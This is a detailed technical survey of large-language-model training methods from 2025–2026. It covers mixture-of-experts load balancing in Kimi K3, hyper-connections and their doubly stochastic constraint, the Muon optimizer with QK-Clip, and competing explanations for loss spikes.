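Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the largest open-weight model of that summer, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Almost every layer has 896 routed experts and two shared ones. The model compresses vectors from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending them to the experts. Its predecessor, described in *Kimi K2* (2025), did not use this compression and had 32 billion active parameters, compared with K3's 104 billion.

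| Model | Routed experts per layer | Used per token | Length of vector sent | Numbers sent per token, each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 7,168 | 57,344 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 | 7,168 | 57,344 |
| Open Athena 535B | 384 | 8 | 3,072 | 24,576 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 3,584 | 57,344 |

K3 uses twice as many experts per token as K2 but sends the same amount of data in each layer. Moonshot used the whole saving from compression to add experts, as Elango and colleagues recommend, whereas Open Athena kept eight experts per token and sent less data. Moonshot reports that K3's overall scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, but that figure also reflects new attention layers, new residual connections and better training data.

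At this size, DeepSeek's way of balancing the load stopped working well, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The bias moves by the same amount γ whether an expert is slightly or badly overloaded. With nearly a thousand experts, a large γ makes the loads swing back and forth, and a small one corrects them too slowly. Moonshot replaced the fixed step with quantile balancing, which calculates the right bias from the scores in one batch:

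1. For each token, find the 17th-highest biased score. This is the cutoff that an expert has to beat to be among the token's 16.
2. For each expert, subtract each token's cutoff from the expert's unbiased score for that token. The difference is the expert's margin for that token.
3. If each expert should get q tokens, sort the expert's margins and set its bias so that exactly q of them end up above zero.

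Suppose an expert has margins of 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and −0.2 for four tokens and should get three of them. Without a bias it gets two. The fourth-largest margin is −0.2, so the new bias is 0.2, and the margins become 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0, so three are positive. With a γ of 0.001, the older rule would have needed 200 training steps to make the same change. The result is approximate, because every expert's bias changes at once and the cutoffs move with them. Sorting millions of margins across a cluster would be slow, so each GPU counts how many fall into each of a few hundred ranges, and the cluster adds up the counts. Open Athena also tested the method on a model with 32 billion parameters before its 535-billion-parameter run.

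K3's compressed path caused another problem because it puts each token's vector through roughly four matrix multiplications in a row, with nothing to limit the vector's size. Moonshot added a normalization before the last multiplication and an activation function whose output cannot exceed 100. Researchers have since traced some loss spikes to MoE layers.

A router that is balanced on average can still send too many tokens to one chip in a particular step. Open Athena drops the excess tokens. DeepSeek instead used duplicate experts when serving V3 to users. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it ran groups of 32 GPUs with nine routed experts on each, which gives 288 places for 256 experts and leaves 32 for duplicates.

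Moonshot's software library *MoonEP* extended the idea to training. After the router assigns a batch's tokens to experts, MoonEP copies selected experts to less busy GPUs so that every GPU processes exactly the same number of tokens. In the backward pass, it adds the copies' gradients to those of the original experts, so no assignment is lost. The extra memory is small because all layers share the space for copies. If K3's experts were divided among 64 GPUs, each GPU would hold 14 of them per layer and need room for 14 copies, which would take about 0.9 GB for the parameters and 1.8 GB for their gradients.

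In Moonshot's tests, the time per training step stayed the same no matter how uneven the routing was. With DeepSeek's library, DeepEP, steps got slower as the imbalance grew, until the program ran out of memory. The tests used only eight GPUs. They also imposed the imbalance artificially, so a run whose router balances the load well would gain less.

Copying an expert between GPUs also uses bandwidth. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (November 2026) proposes dividing the experts into groups, each with its own router and GPUs. Its software uses MoonEP within each group, so it never has to copy an expert outside that group's GPUs.

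## Changing the residual connection and the optimizer, 2024–2026

Most of the work on mixture-of-experts layers aimed to move less data, while two other changes in these years aimed to reach a lower loss with the same number of FLOPs. Hyper-connections widen the residual path between layers, and Muon replaces Adam as the optimizer for most of the parameters. Both gave clear gains in small models. In larger models, both made some values inside the network grow until training became unstable, so developers had to add constraints before relying on either.

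### Hyper-connections

With an ordinary residual connection, everything that one attention or feed-forward block passes to a later one has to fit in a single vector per token. A longer vector would hold more but would also enlarge every matrix in the model. In 2024 Defa Zhu and colleagues proposed carrying several vectors, called streams, for each token and giving each block a learned combination of them.

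With n streams (usually four) of length d, the state X_l before block l is a table with n rows and d columns. The update is

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

where F_l is the attention or feed-forward block. The three learned pieces are:

- **Read weights** A_l, n numbers that combine the streams into the single vector the block works on.
- **Write weights** C_l, n numbers that set how much of the block's output goes into each stream.
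- **Mixing matrix** B_l, an n × n matrix that blends the streams with one another.

The ordinary residual connection is the case n = 1 with all three numbers fixed at 1. With four streams there are 4 + 4 + 16 = 24 numbers, which a small learned projection computes from the streams for every token at every block. The block still works on vectors of length d. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra work adds less than 1% to a model's FLOPs.

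The danger lies in the mixing matrix. A signal that enters at block l reaches block L as

B_(L−1) × … × B_(l+1) × B_l × X_l

This brings back the exponential factor that He and colleagues found when they multiplied the shortcut by a constant, except that the constant is now a matrix.

Suppose a model mixes two streams at every block using the same matrix, with rows (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9). If both streams start at 1, each becomes 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 after one block. A Transformer with 30 layers has 60 blocks, so the mixing alone would increase each stream to 1.2^60, or about 56,000. Dividing the matrix by 1.2 gives rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which each sum to 1, so both streams stay at 1 through any number of blocks.

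A matrix whose rows sum to 1 can still amplify the signal if some entries are negative. For example, a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) turns streams holding 1 and −1 into 3 and −3, tripling that signal at every block. Without negative entries, each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and cannot exceed the largest of them. The columns matter too, because the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same matrices with rows and columns swapped.

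### The constraint in mHC

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *mHC*, trained a 27-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at DeepSeek with four streams and unconstrained mixing. Around step 12,000, the loss and the size of the gradient surged. They measured how much the product of the mixing matrices could enlarge a signal, using its largest row sum for the forward pass and its largest column sum for the backward pass. This gain peaked at about 3,000. An average enlargement of 14% per block is enough to produce a gain that large over 60 blocks.

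Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), forces every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix cannot lengthen a signal. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the guarantee holds at any depth.

The network still predicts 16 unconstrained numbers, and the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm turns them into a matrix of the right kind:

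1. Replace each number with its exponential, which makes it positive.
2. Divide each column by its sum.
3. Divide each row by its sum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 20 times in all.

Suppose step 1 gives a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (4, 1) and (1, 1). After one round, the rows are (0.62, 0.38) and (0.29, 0.71). Each row sums to 1, but the columns sum to 0.90 and 1.10 because rescaling the rows changed the column sums. With further rounds, the rows approach (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), where every row and column sums to 1. Since 20 rounds give only an approximation, the measured gain in mHC was not exactly 1 and peaked at about 1.6.

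The constrained 27-billion-parameter model finished with a training loss 0.021 below that of a model with ordinary residual connections. On benchmarks, the three versions scored:

| Benchmark | Ordinary residual connections | Unconstrained hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
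| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 53.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 |

The unconstrained model beat the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks despite its loss surge, and the constraint added less than a point to the average score. Unconstrained mixing was therefore risky but still worth using at 27 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues also trained models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the advantage of mHC over ordinary connections shrank slightly as the models grew.

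DeepSeek later used mHC in V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* describes frequent numerical instability when engineers stacked many layers of unconstrained hyper-connections. The paper does not include a full-size run without the constraint, so the size of the benefit at that scale is unknown.

### What four streams cost in time

Hyper-connections add very little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, so their FLOP count is misleading, as attention's was before FlashAttention. At each block, an ordinary residual connection reads two vectors per token from memory and writes one. Xie and colleagues counted about 21 reads and 13 writes for a straightforward version with four streams, more than ten times as much traffic. The backward pass also needs more stored activations. With pipeline parallelism, each group of layers has to send four vectors per token to the next group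 instead of one. For V4-Pro, whose vectors have 7,168 numbers, that is 57 KB per token in BF16 instead of 14 KB.

When several operations read the same data, DeepSeek's engineers merged them into one GPU program so that they could share each read. They discarded the extra activations and recomputed them in the backward pass, and they adapted the DualPipe schedule so that the GPUs could compute during the larger transfers. With these changes, mHC added 6.7% to training time.

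*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* changes the model itself to cut memory traffic further. In the original design, the chip reads all the streams to compute a block's read weights, then reads them again to apply those weights. V4.1-Flash instead applies the read weights that the previous block produced, so the chip reads the streams only once. This cuts memory traffic at each block from 20 vectors per token to 10. DeepSeek found that the change did negligible harm to quality. DeepSeek uses the faster one-pass program only to serve the model, and kept the older programs for pretraining.

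### Outliers that the constraint does not catch

Doubly stochastic mixing controls what happens to a signal already in the streams, but not how much each block adds. In mHC, every write weight is 2 × sigmoid(z), where z is a number the network predicts. When z is 0, the weight is 1, as in an ordinary residual connection, but it can rise towards 2.

Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports that this caused problems in a mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, 13.2 billion of them active. Write weights above 1 amplified the output of successive blocks, and extreme activations accumulated with depth. The team gradually lowered the factor from 2 to 1 during pretraining. The write weights behaved as before early in training, when z is near 0 and an output weight of 1 is useful, but by the end they could no longer exceed 1. Motif Technologies preferred this to clipping activations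 directly.

Wang and Qiu (2026), in *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, point out that the projection can also fail because Sinkhorn-Knopp can converge slowly, particularly when the predicted numbers are large. After a fixed 20 rounds, the result may not be doubly stochastic, and nothing then limits how much it enlarges a signal. For a 4 × 4 matrix, they reduced the problem to three unknowns and solved it with Newton's method, which uses a function's curvature to find its minimum in a few steps. Their version was over 20 times as fast on large batches, and its row and column sums were far closer to 1.

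### Whether mixing is worth having

Zhang and colleagues, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the social media company Xiaohongshu, took hyper-connections apart to find out which pieces matter. They trained variants of a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and compared loss and the average score on five benchmarks. "Fixed" weights in this table read the plain average of the streams and write the block's full output to each:

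| Read and write weights | Mixing matrix | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary residual connection) | None | 1.678 | 52.4 |
| Learned | Unconstrained | 1.657 | 56.2 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 | 55.0 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 | 55.4 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 | 56.0 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 | 52.5 |

One-point differences in the average score may be noise, but the pattern is clear. Learned read and write weights without any mixing give nearly the whole gain, as does unconstrained mixing without learned weights. Doubly stochastic mixing alone gives no gain.

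The last result follows from the algebra. Every doubly stochastic mixing matrix leaves the average of the streams unchanged. If each block reads that average, it receives exactly what an ordinary residual connection would have given it, so the constraint that makes mixing safe also removes its benefit.

This fits an earlier result from Xie and colleagues. In a preliminary test of hyper-connections, adding the mixing matrix alone lowered the loss by 0.022, and adding the read and write weights as well brought the total reduction to only 0.027, so they concluded that mixing mattered most. Both findings can be true because the mixing matrix in ordinary hyper-connections is unconstrained.

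Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the mixing matrix and kept the learned weights. This makes the streams a running sum, so a block can build its input from the streams as they stood a few blocks earlier, plus the right multiple of each output since then, without rewriting all four streams in between. The design, called SimpleHC, does this for groups of four blocks and computes all their read and write weights from the streams at the start of the group. Memory traffic falls from 18 vectors per token at each block to 9. Dropping the matrix alone would not reduce traffic, because a well-written mHC program already combines mixing with the step that writes to the streams.

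Hyper-connections add a smaller percentage to training time in wider models, because the work of handling the streams grows in proportion to the length of the vectors, while the work in the experts grows with the square of that length. SimpleHC therefore saves a smaller percentage of training time in wider models. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, mHC added 26.8% to training time and SimpleHC added 6.3%. With vectors of 6,144 numbers, mHC added about 7.0% and SimpleHC about 2.4%. In a model with 30 billion parameters, both had a loss of 1.561, compared with 1.579 for ordinary residual connections.

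The researchers also tried to provoke instability by training a 64-layer model with 230 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, at ten times the usual learning rate. The gradient spiked to about 1.9 million with mHC but stayed bounded without mixing. In one event they captured, the extreme values first appeared in the output of a mixture-of-experts layer. In another, the Sinkhorn-Knopp rounds had not converged, and the rows of a mixing matrix summed to 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying by that matrix made the outliers about 40% larger. The network also predicts the mixing matrix from the streams, which gives the gradient a second route back. In one spike, the gradient along that route was about nine times as large as along the main path.

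Training with a learning rate ten times too high is an artificial test, and the team that ran it was promoting a rival design. Even so, the 230-billion-parameter model shows that mHC's guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory. Tencent had already removed mixing from its Hy4 preview model.

### How Muon updates a matrix

Adam adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each parameter matrix as a unit. It accumulates recent gradients in a momentum matrix, then makes that matrix's singular values roughly equal before using it as an update.

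A matrix can stretch vectors by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values measure this stretching. A momentum matrix often has a few large singular values and many small ones, so using it directly as the update mostly moves the parameters along a few directions. Muon pushes all the singular values towards 1 without changing the directions. The resulting update is close to an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the lengths of vectors, so it moves the parameters about equally far in every direction.

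Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow on accelerators, which are best at multiplying matrices. Muon uses Newton-Schulz steps, which need only multiplications:

M → aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M

Each step turns every singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. DeepSeek-V4 first scales M so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then takes ten steps. The first eight use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which more than triples small values at each step. A singular value of 0.01 becomes 0.03, then 0.12, then 0.40. But these coefficients don't make the value converge, and from the fourth step it moves between about 0.7 and 1.1. The last two steps use 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which make it converge to 1, taking it from 1.086 to 1.006 and then to 1.00002.

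Muon's Newton-Schulz steps add little computation because they run once per training step, regardless of how many tokens the step covers. For a square matrix of width n, ten Newton-Schulz steps take about 60n³ FLOPs, and training the matrix takes 6n² FLOPs per token, so the update takes the same computation as training on 10n extra tokens. With a width of 7,168, that is about 72,000 tokens, less than 0.1% of V4-Pro's largest batch of 94.4 million. For an expert, the figure rises to about 2% because each expert processes only a small share of the batch. Muon also stores one running quantity per parameter where Adam stores two, which saves 4 bytes per parameter in FP32.

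### Scaling Muon up

Muon worked well for training small language models, but it was unclear whether it would work for large ones. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), from Moonshot, identified two changes that Muon needed to work at larger scale.

The first was weight decay, which limits the growth of the weight matrices. Orthogonalization makes every update about the same size even when the gradient is tiny, so without weight decay the matrices could keep growing. *AdaMuon* (2025) explains that the weights could then leave the range in which BF16 is precise.

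The second was the scale of the update. An orthogonal update for an m × n matrix has min(m, n) singular values equal to 1, and so a typical entry of

1 / √max(m, n)

Muon's update has entries of about 0.031 for a matrix of width 1,024 and about 0.012 for one of width 7,168, so the same learning rate changes their weights by different amounts. Adam, which still trains the embedding and the normalization layers, makes updates of another size. Multiplying Muon's update for an m × n matrix by 0.2 × √max(m, n) brings a typical entry to 0.2, about the size of an Adam update, so one learning rate suits the whole model. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that developers used a factor of 0.2 for Kimi K2 and for Moonlight, Moonshot's earlier test model, and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4.

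With both changes, Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, in scaling experiments by Moonshot's researchers. That compute-equivalent gain of about 2 matches roughly six months of growth in compute budgets at the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite. The researchers then trained Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

A new optimizer can look better than an older one merely because the settings suit it. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined a variant of Muon that changes the strength of weight decay during training. When both methods used the same settings, the variant looked much better than plain Muon. After the researchers tuned both properly, only about 10% of that advantage remained in the smallest model, 13% in the next and 21% in the largest. All three models were tiny, with 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, and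 none of the runs compared Muon with Adam.

Developers' adoption of Muon is a different kind of evidence. Moonshot used it for Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. DeepSeek chose it for V4 because it converged faster and made training more stable, though *DeepSeek-V4* includes no measurements of either benefit. Motif Technologies used it throughout Motif 3, and Zhang and colleagues used it in their hyper-connection experiments.

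### Attention logits under Muon

When Moonshot scaled up Muon for Kimi K2, attention logits kept growing during training despite weight decay. QK-norm had fixed the same problem in ViT-22B.

Moonshot's cure, QK-Clip, acts on the parameters after an update. For each attention head, the software finds the largest logit S from recent batches and compares it with a threshold τ:

if S > τ, multiply the head's query and key matrices by √(τ / S) each

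With a threshold of τ = 100 and a largest logit of 400, the query and key weight matrices both shrink by half, and every logit falls to a quarter of its size. Unlike QK-norm, QK-Clip adds no operation to the forward pass. Moonshot combined it with Muon and called the result MuonClip.

Motif Technologies adopted QK-Clip for its own model, where five query heads share each key head, and found that the equal split failed. The shared key matrix shrank faster than training could restore it, until its values approached zero. The five query heads pull the key in directions that partly cancel, so it recovers more slowly than each query does. The team moved most of the reduction to the queries. If G heads share a key, and γ stands for τ / S, the factors become

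key: γ^r

query: γ^(1 − r)

with r = 1 / (1 + √G)

For G = 5, r is about 0.31. The head's logits have to fall to a quarter, so its query matrix is multiplied by 0.38 and its key matrix by 0.65, which still gives a product of 0.25.

S was hard to find because FlashAttention discards the scores as it goes. But it tracks the largest score in each row, so Motif's engineers changed it to return the largest score for each head. They checked and clipped every ten steps, with a threshold of 100 for most of pretraining and 200 when they trained on texts of 256,000 tokens.

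DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon without QK-Clip. It normalizes the queries and stored entries just before attention, a form of QK-norm. Each query and entry has 512 elements, so without a learned scale the logits cannot exceed √512, or about 23.

V4's attention design makes keys easy to normalize because every head uses the same stored entry as both key and value, so the software normalizes it once. Kimi K2 and Motif 3 use forms of latent attention, whose cache does not hold each head's finished keys. The software would have to rebuild those keys for every generated token in order to normalize them. QK-Clip does not change generation, but it requires monitoring the logits throughout training.

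### Whole matrices and sharded memory

Muon also conflicts with ZeRO, which can split a matrix at any point when it shards gradients and optimizer state. Adam still works when matrices are split this way, but Muon needs the full momentum matrix M for its Newton-Schulz steps. An accelerator that holds only an eighth of M's rows cannot compute MMᵀ.

The simplest solution is for every accelerator to gather the whole matrix, orthogonalize it, and keep only its own part of the result. Moonshot's first distributed version of Muon worked this way, according to Motif Technologies. If eight accelerators share a matrix, they all do the same calculation, which is eight times the necessary work.

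DeepSeek avoided splitting the matrices at all. V4's software treats the two kinds of parameters differently:

- **Dense parameters.** An algorithm hands out whole matrices so that each accelerator gets about the same amount, and never more than five. The software pads the smaller shares to the size of the largest, which typically costs less than 10% extra memory. Because there are few matrices to hand out, DeepSeek limits how many accelerators take part. When data parallelism covers more of them, the additional groups repeat the calculation.
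- **Experts.** Each expert matrix gets its own Muon update. The software lays all of them end to end and adds padding so that the boundaries between accelerators never fall inside a matrix.

The second case is easier because V4-Pro has so many experts. With 61 layers, 384 routed experts per layer and three matrices per expert, it has about 70,000 expert matrices, each with 22 million parameters. Distributing that many matrices evenly across accelerators wastes almost nothing, and DeepSeek set no limit on the number of accelerators. A dense model with the same number of parameters would have far fewer and far larger matrices. Mixture of experts makes communication harder in most other respects, but here it makes the matrices easier to distribute evenly.

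DeepSeek also found that the Newton-Schulz steps remain stable in BF16, so its engineers could send the experts' gradients between accelerators in BF16 instead of FP32, which halved the traffic. Each accelerator still adds up the gradients in FP32 after they arrive, so rounding errors do not accumulate in the sum.

Motif Technologies kept its dense matrices sharded across accelerators and assigned each matrix to one accelerator, its owner. The others send their pieces of the matrix to the owner, which orthogonalizes it and returns each piece of the update. While the data for one group of matrices is in transit, the owners compute on another group. Motif's experts need no such exchange, because each accelerator already holds complete matrices for its share of the experts.

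For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek modified Muon to split the query and key matrices by attention head and orthogonalize each head's part separately, so that heads with different roles do not share one correction. DeepSeek found that this worked better than ordinary Muon, and Moonshot used the same approach for Kimi K3.

Embeddings needed a different method. V4.1-Flash has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables that store information about short word sequences, and Adam's two running averages for them would take about 1.6 TB in FP32. For embeddings, DeepSeek replaced Adam with a method that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a momentum matrix, much as in Sinkhorn-Knopp, until every token and every feature gets an update of about the same size. This method stores one number per parameter instead of two, and it also trained better than Adam in DeepSeek's tests.

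## What causes loss spikes: explanations tested in 2025 and 2026

Developers found many of the constraints that stabilized hyper-connections and Muon without knowing exactly what caused the loss spikes. In 2026, three research groups reproduced training failures in models with 5 million to 3 billion parameters. They blamed three different things: rounding error, the curvature of the loss, and attention matrices that lose rank. DeepSeek traced the spikes in its much larger models to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers.

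### Rounding error in the output layer

Chen and colleagues showed in experiments that skipping a bad batch only delays a spike. They also distinguish two kinds of spike. In a fast spike, the loss rises suddenly but usually recovers. A "time-bomb" spike comes late in a run that had looked healthy, and the loss never comes back down.

Fast spikes depended on whether RMSNorm used gains, which are learned numbers that multiply its output. Most models include them, but some don't. In five pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used gains, every run without them had fast spikes and every run with them trained smoothly. The loss during a spike also depended heavily on the exact text. At the peak of one spike, a 162-million-parameter model given a passage ending in "Command" put almost all its probability on the wrong next token, for a loss of 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut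 the loss to 12.7.

Time-bomb spikes start with the Adam optimizer. The output layer multiplies the model's final vector h by a table E, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The gradient for row i and element j is (p_i − y_i) × h_j, where p_i is the predicted probability of token i, and y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the y's, so the gradients in each column cancel:

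Σ_i (p_i − y_i) × h_j = (1 − 1) × h_j = 0

Plain gradient descent therefore never moves the average row of E, but Adam does because it divides each gradient by its typical size. Suppose a column has gradients of −0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which sum to zero. If they have been about that size for a while, Adam turns them into roughly −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1. Over a long run, the average row drifts, which makes the average logit drift too.

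This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic. As with router logits, adding the same number c to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by e^c, which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. The gradient that the output layer passes back to h doesn't change either, because the drift's contribution is multiplied by the same zero sum.

Shifting all logits by the same amount normally leaves their softmax probabilities unchanged, but rounding can break this cancellation, including in a router. For example, if logits of 0 and 1 both drift down by 1,025, they round to the same number in BF16, so their probabilities change from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.5 and 0.5.

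To test this, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the number format of the output layer. They counted a run as a time bomb if, in its second half, the loss on held-out text stayed at least 0.01 above its best value for three checks in a row. The table shows how many of five runs failed at each peak learning rate. A dash marks a combination with no reported result.

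| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| BF16 with an FP32 master copy | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 throughout | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits grew in the FP32 runs too, so growth alone did not cause the failures. This test made one change and had five repetitions, which makes it cleaner than any test of the other three explanations.

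Running the output layer in FP32 fixes the problem but slows training, because the layer is one of the largest matrix multiplications in the model and FP32 is much slower. Chen and colleagues propose using gradient descent with momentum for that layer only, which keeps the sum of the gradients at zero. The momentum has to be high (0.99 instead of the usual 0.9), partly because the layer no longer gets the boost that Adam gives to rare tokens.

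In a separate test on 404-million-parameter models without gains, this method was stable at every learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and reached a loss of 3.167 at 0.3. Adam diverged at 0.3 with or without z-loss, a penalty that limits drift in the output logits. At 0.1, Adam with z-loss reached a slightly lower loss than the new method (3.161 against 3.186), so the new method's main advantage is that it tolerates high learning rates. When BF16 was used throughout, the new method learned noticeably more slowly than the other fixes.

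Chen and colleagues argue that z-loss and the other known cures work by limiting rounding error. This fits their measurements, in which the error stayed small with every cure. But any method that keeps logits small also keeps their rounding error small, so this is weaker evidence than the FP32 comparison. Another of their experiments suggests that rounding in the output logits is only part of the cause. It used a corrected loss calculation that stops the correct token's gradient from rounding to zero. With this correction and an FP32 master copy, none of the runs failed within 16 billion tokens, even though the logits kept growing. With BF16 throughout, all five still failed, but later.

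### Curvature that rises with depth

The curvature explanation starts from a limit on how far an optimizer can safely move in one step. Take a loss of ½λθ² with a single parameter θ, where λ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as θ moves. The gradient is λθ, so a step with learning rate η gives

θ → θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ) × θ

If the curvature λ is 10 and the learning rate η is 0.15, each step multiplies the parameter θ by −0.5, so θ shrinks towards the minimum. If η is 0.25, the factor is −1.5, and θ overshoots further each time. This divergence happens when ηλ exceeds 2. In a network, λ is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. For Adam, λ is the curvature after Adam's rescaling, and the limit on ηλ is about 38 with common settings. A run with a higher learning rate therefore becomes unstable at a lower curvature.

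Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*, measured this quantity in models with up to 3 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters has about 10^19 second derivatives, too many to store, but software can multiply a vector by the full matrix of them without building it, using about as much compute as two backward passes. Repeating the multiplication turns the vector towards the direction of greatest curvature. That direction changes little from one training step to the next, so starting from the previous answer gave accurate results after about five multiplications. Starting from a random vector was less accurate even after 20. Five multiplications still take about ten backward passes, several times the work of an ordinary training step on the same batch, so the method is better suited to studying runs than to continuously monitoring large ones.

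The group trained models of the same width with 8, 16 and 32 layers (640 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters) at a peak learning rate of 0.008. The 8-layer model trained smoothly, but in the two deeper models curvature surged during learning-rate warmup and training diverged. Adam partly corrects for such surges, since larger gradients raise its running average of squared gradients and so reduce its step size. But that average takes many steps to respond, and curvature can surge faster than it adjusts.

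Their fix, architecture warm-up, starts training with a shallow network. Half the layers begin frozen with their weights at zero, so the residual connection carries each token's vector through them unchanged. After 2,000 steps of learning-rate warmup, the software unfreezes these layers in four groups, 500 steps apart. The timing hardly mattered, and unfreezing them all at once worked about as well.

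In a 16-layer model trained at the same high learning rate, the method gave much lower perplexity than the competing methods on three text collections. An asterisk marks a run that diverged.

| Training text | No remedy | QK-norm | QK-Clip | Architecture warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | * | 49.88 | * | 25.02 |
| DCLM | 165.62 | 61.57 | * | 22.64 |
| OLMo-Mix | * | * | * | 18.54 |

A learning rate of 0.008 is 20 times the group's standard of 0.0004 for such models. At that standard rate, architecture warm-up without learning-rate warmup only matched an ordinary run. The gap to QK-norm was also smaller on a longer run of 25 billion tokens, with perplexities of 18.35 and 20.28.

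If every weight matrix in the unfrozen layers started at exactly zero, as the published description says, those layers could never start learning. A Llama-style block has no bias terms, and the gradient of each weight matrix is multiplied by another matrix in the same block, so all the gradients would be zero too. Either the code differs from the description, perhaps by starting from small random values, or the unfrozen layers stayed inactive and the 16-layer model behaved like a stable 8-layer one. Until someone checks, the comparison with QK-norm is hard to interpret, but this does not affect the curvature measurements.

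### Attention matrices that lose rank

Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, looked for warning signs in the parameter matrices. They measured each matrix's stable rank, which uses the same singular values that Muon evens out in its updates:

stable rank = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest singular value)²

A matrix with 100 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 100. If one of them rises to 10, the stable rank falls to about 2, because a single direction dominates. If the sum of squares stays at 100 while the stable rank falls from 100 to 4, the largest singular value rises from 1 to 5, and the matrix can stretch a vector five times as much.

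Stretching in one layer does not cause an explosion if the next layer stretches a different direction. Ren and colleagues therefore also measured alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the direction that one layer stretches most matches that of the next. If each of L layers can stretch a vector at least M-fold and the alignment is at least a, the whole stack can stretch one by at least

(a × M)^L / a

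With 24 layers, M = 1.5 and a = 0.8, the formula guarantees about 100-fold growth. With a = 0.6, a × M falls below 1 and the formula no longer guarantees any growth.

In a 5-million-parameter model with 24 layers, stable rank fell sharply around step 20,000. The gradient then began to explode, and training collapsed around step 30,000. Training also collapsed around step 50,000 in a model with 40 million parameters, around step 2,000 in a dense model with 1 billion, and around step 3,000 in a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion. All of these runs collapsed even though their gradients were clipped at 1.0.

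Every 100 steps, the MSign optimizer makes all of a weight matrix's nonzero singular values equal, then rescales the matrix to its previous overall size. In the example with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1, all 100 would become about 1.41. Muon does something similar, but to each update rather than to the weights. The drawback of MSign is that it strengthens weak directions that may hold mostly noise, and the group leaves a better way of rescaling to later work.

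All four models trained stably with MSign. In the two smaller models, applying it only to the attention matrices prevented the collapse, while applying it only to the feed-forward matrices did not. Applying it to both gave the best perplexity. Resetting every 10,000 steps was still enough, but every 100,000 steps was not. By FLOP count, the resets should add less than 0.1% overhead, but they slowed training of the three larger models by 4.6–6.7%, mainly because the chips have to gather whole matrices and interrupt other work.

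Ren and colleagues claim only that falling rank and rising alignment are sufficient for a collapse, and say that other failures may have other causes. Their theory of why rank falls relies on strong assumptions that may not hold in real models. Their main comparison is only with AdamW, so it does not show whether QK-norm would have prevented collapse in the same runs.

### Extreme values in the experts

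DeepSeek studied loss spikes in its most important training runs. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, rolling back to a checkpoint restored training only temporarily. The spikes always came with outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers, and routing tokens to experts seemed to make the outliers worse. DeepSeek used two remedies.

The remedy aimed at routing, called anticipatory routing, has the model compute with its current parameters but pick experts using the parameters from some steps earlier. With a lag of ten steps, an outlier that appears at step 1,000 cannot change where tokens go until step 1,010, which breaks the loop between outliers and routing. To avoid loading two sets of parameters, the software fetches the text for step 1,000 at step 990, runs it through the model once, and stores the chosen experts.

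That extra forward pass would normally make each step about a third longer. DeepSeek reduced the added time to about 20% by overlapping the pass with other work. It also uses the method only after a spike, when the software rolls training back a short way, trains with anticipatory routing for a while, and then returns to normal. If the method ran for 5% of training, it would add about 1% to the total time.

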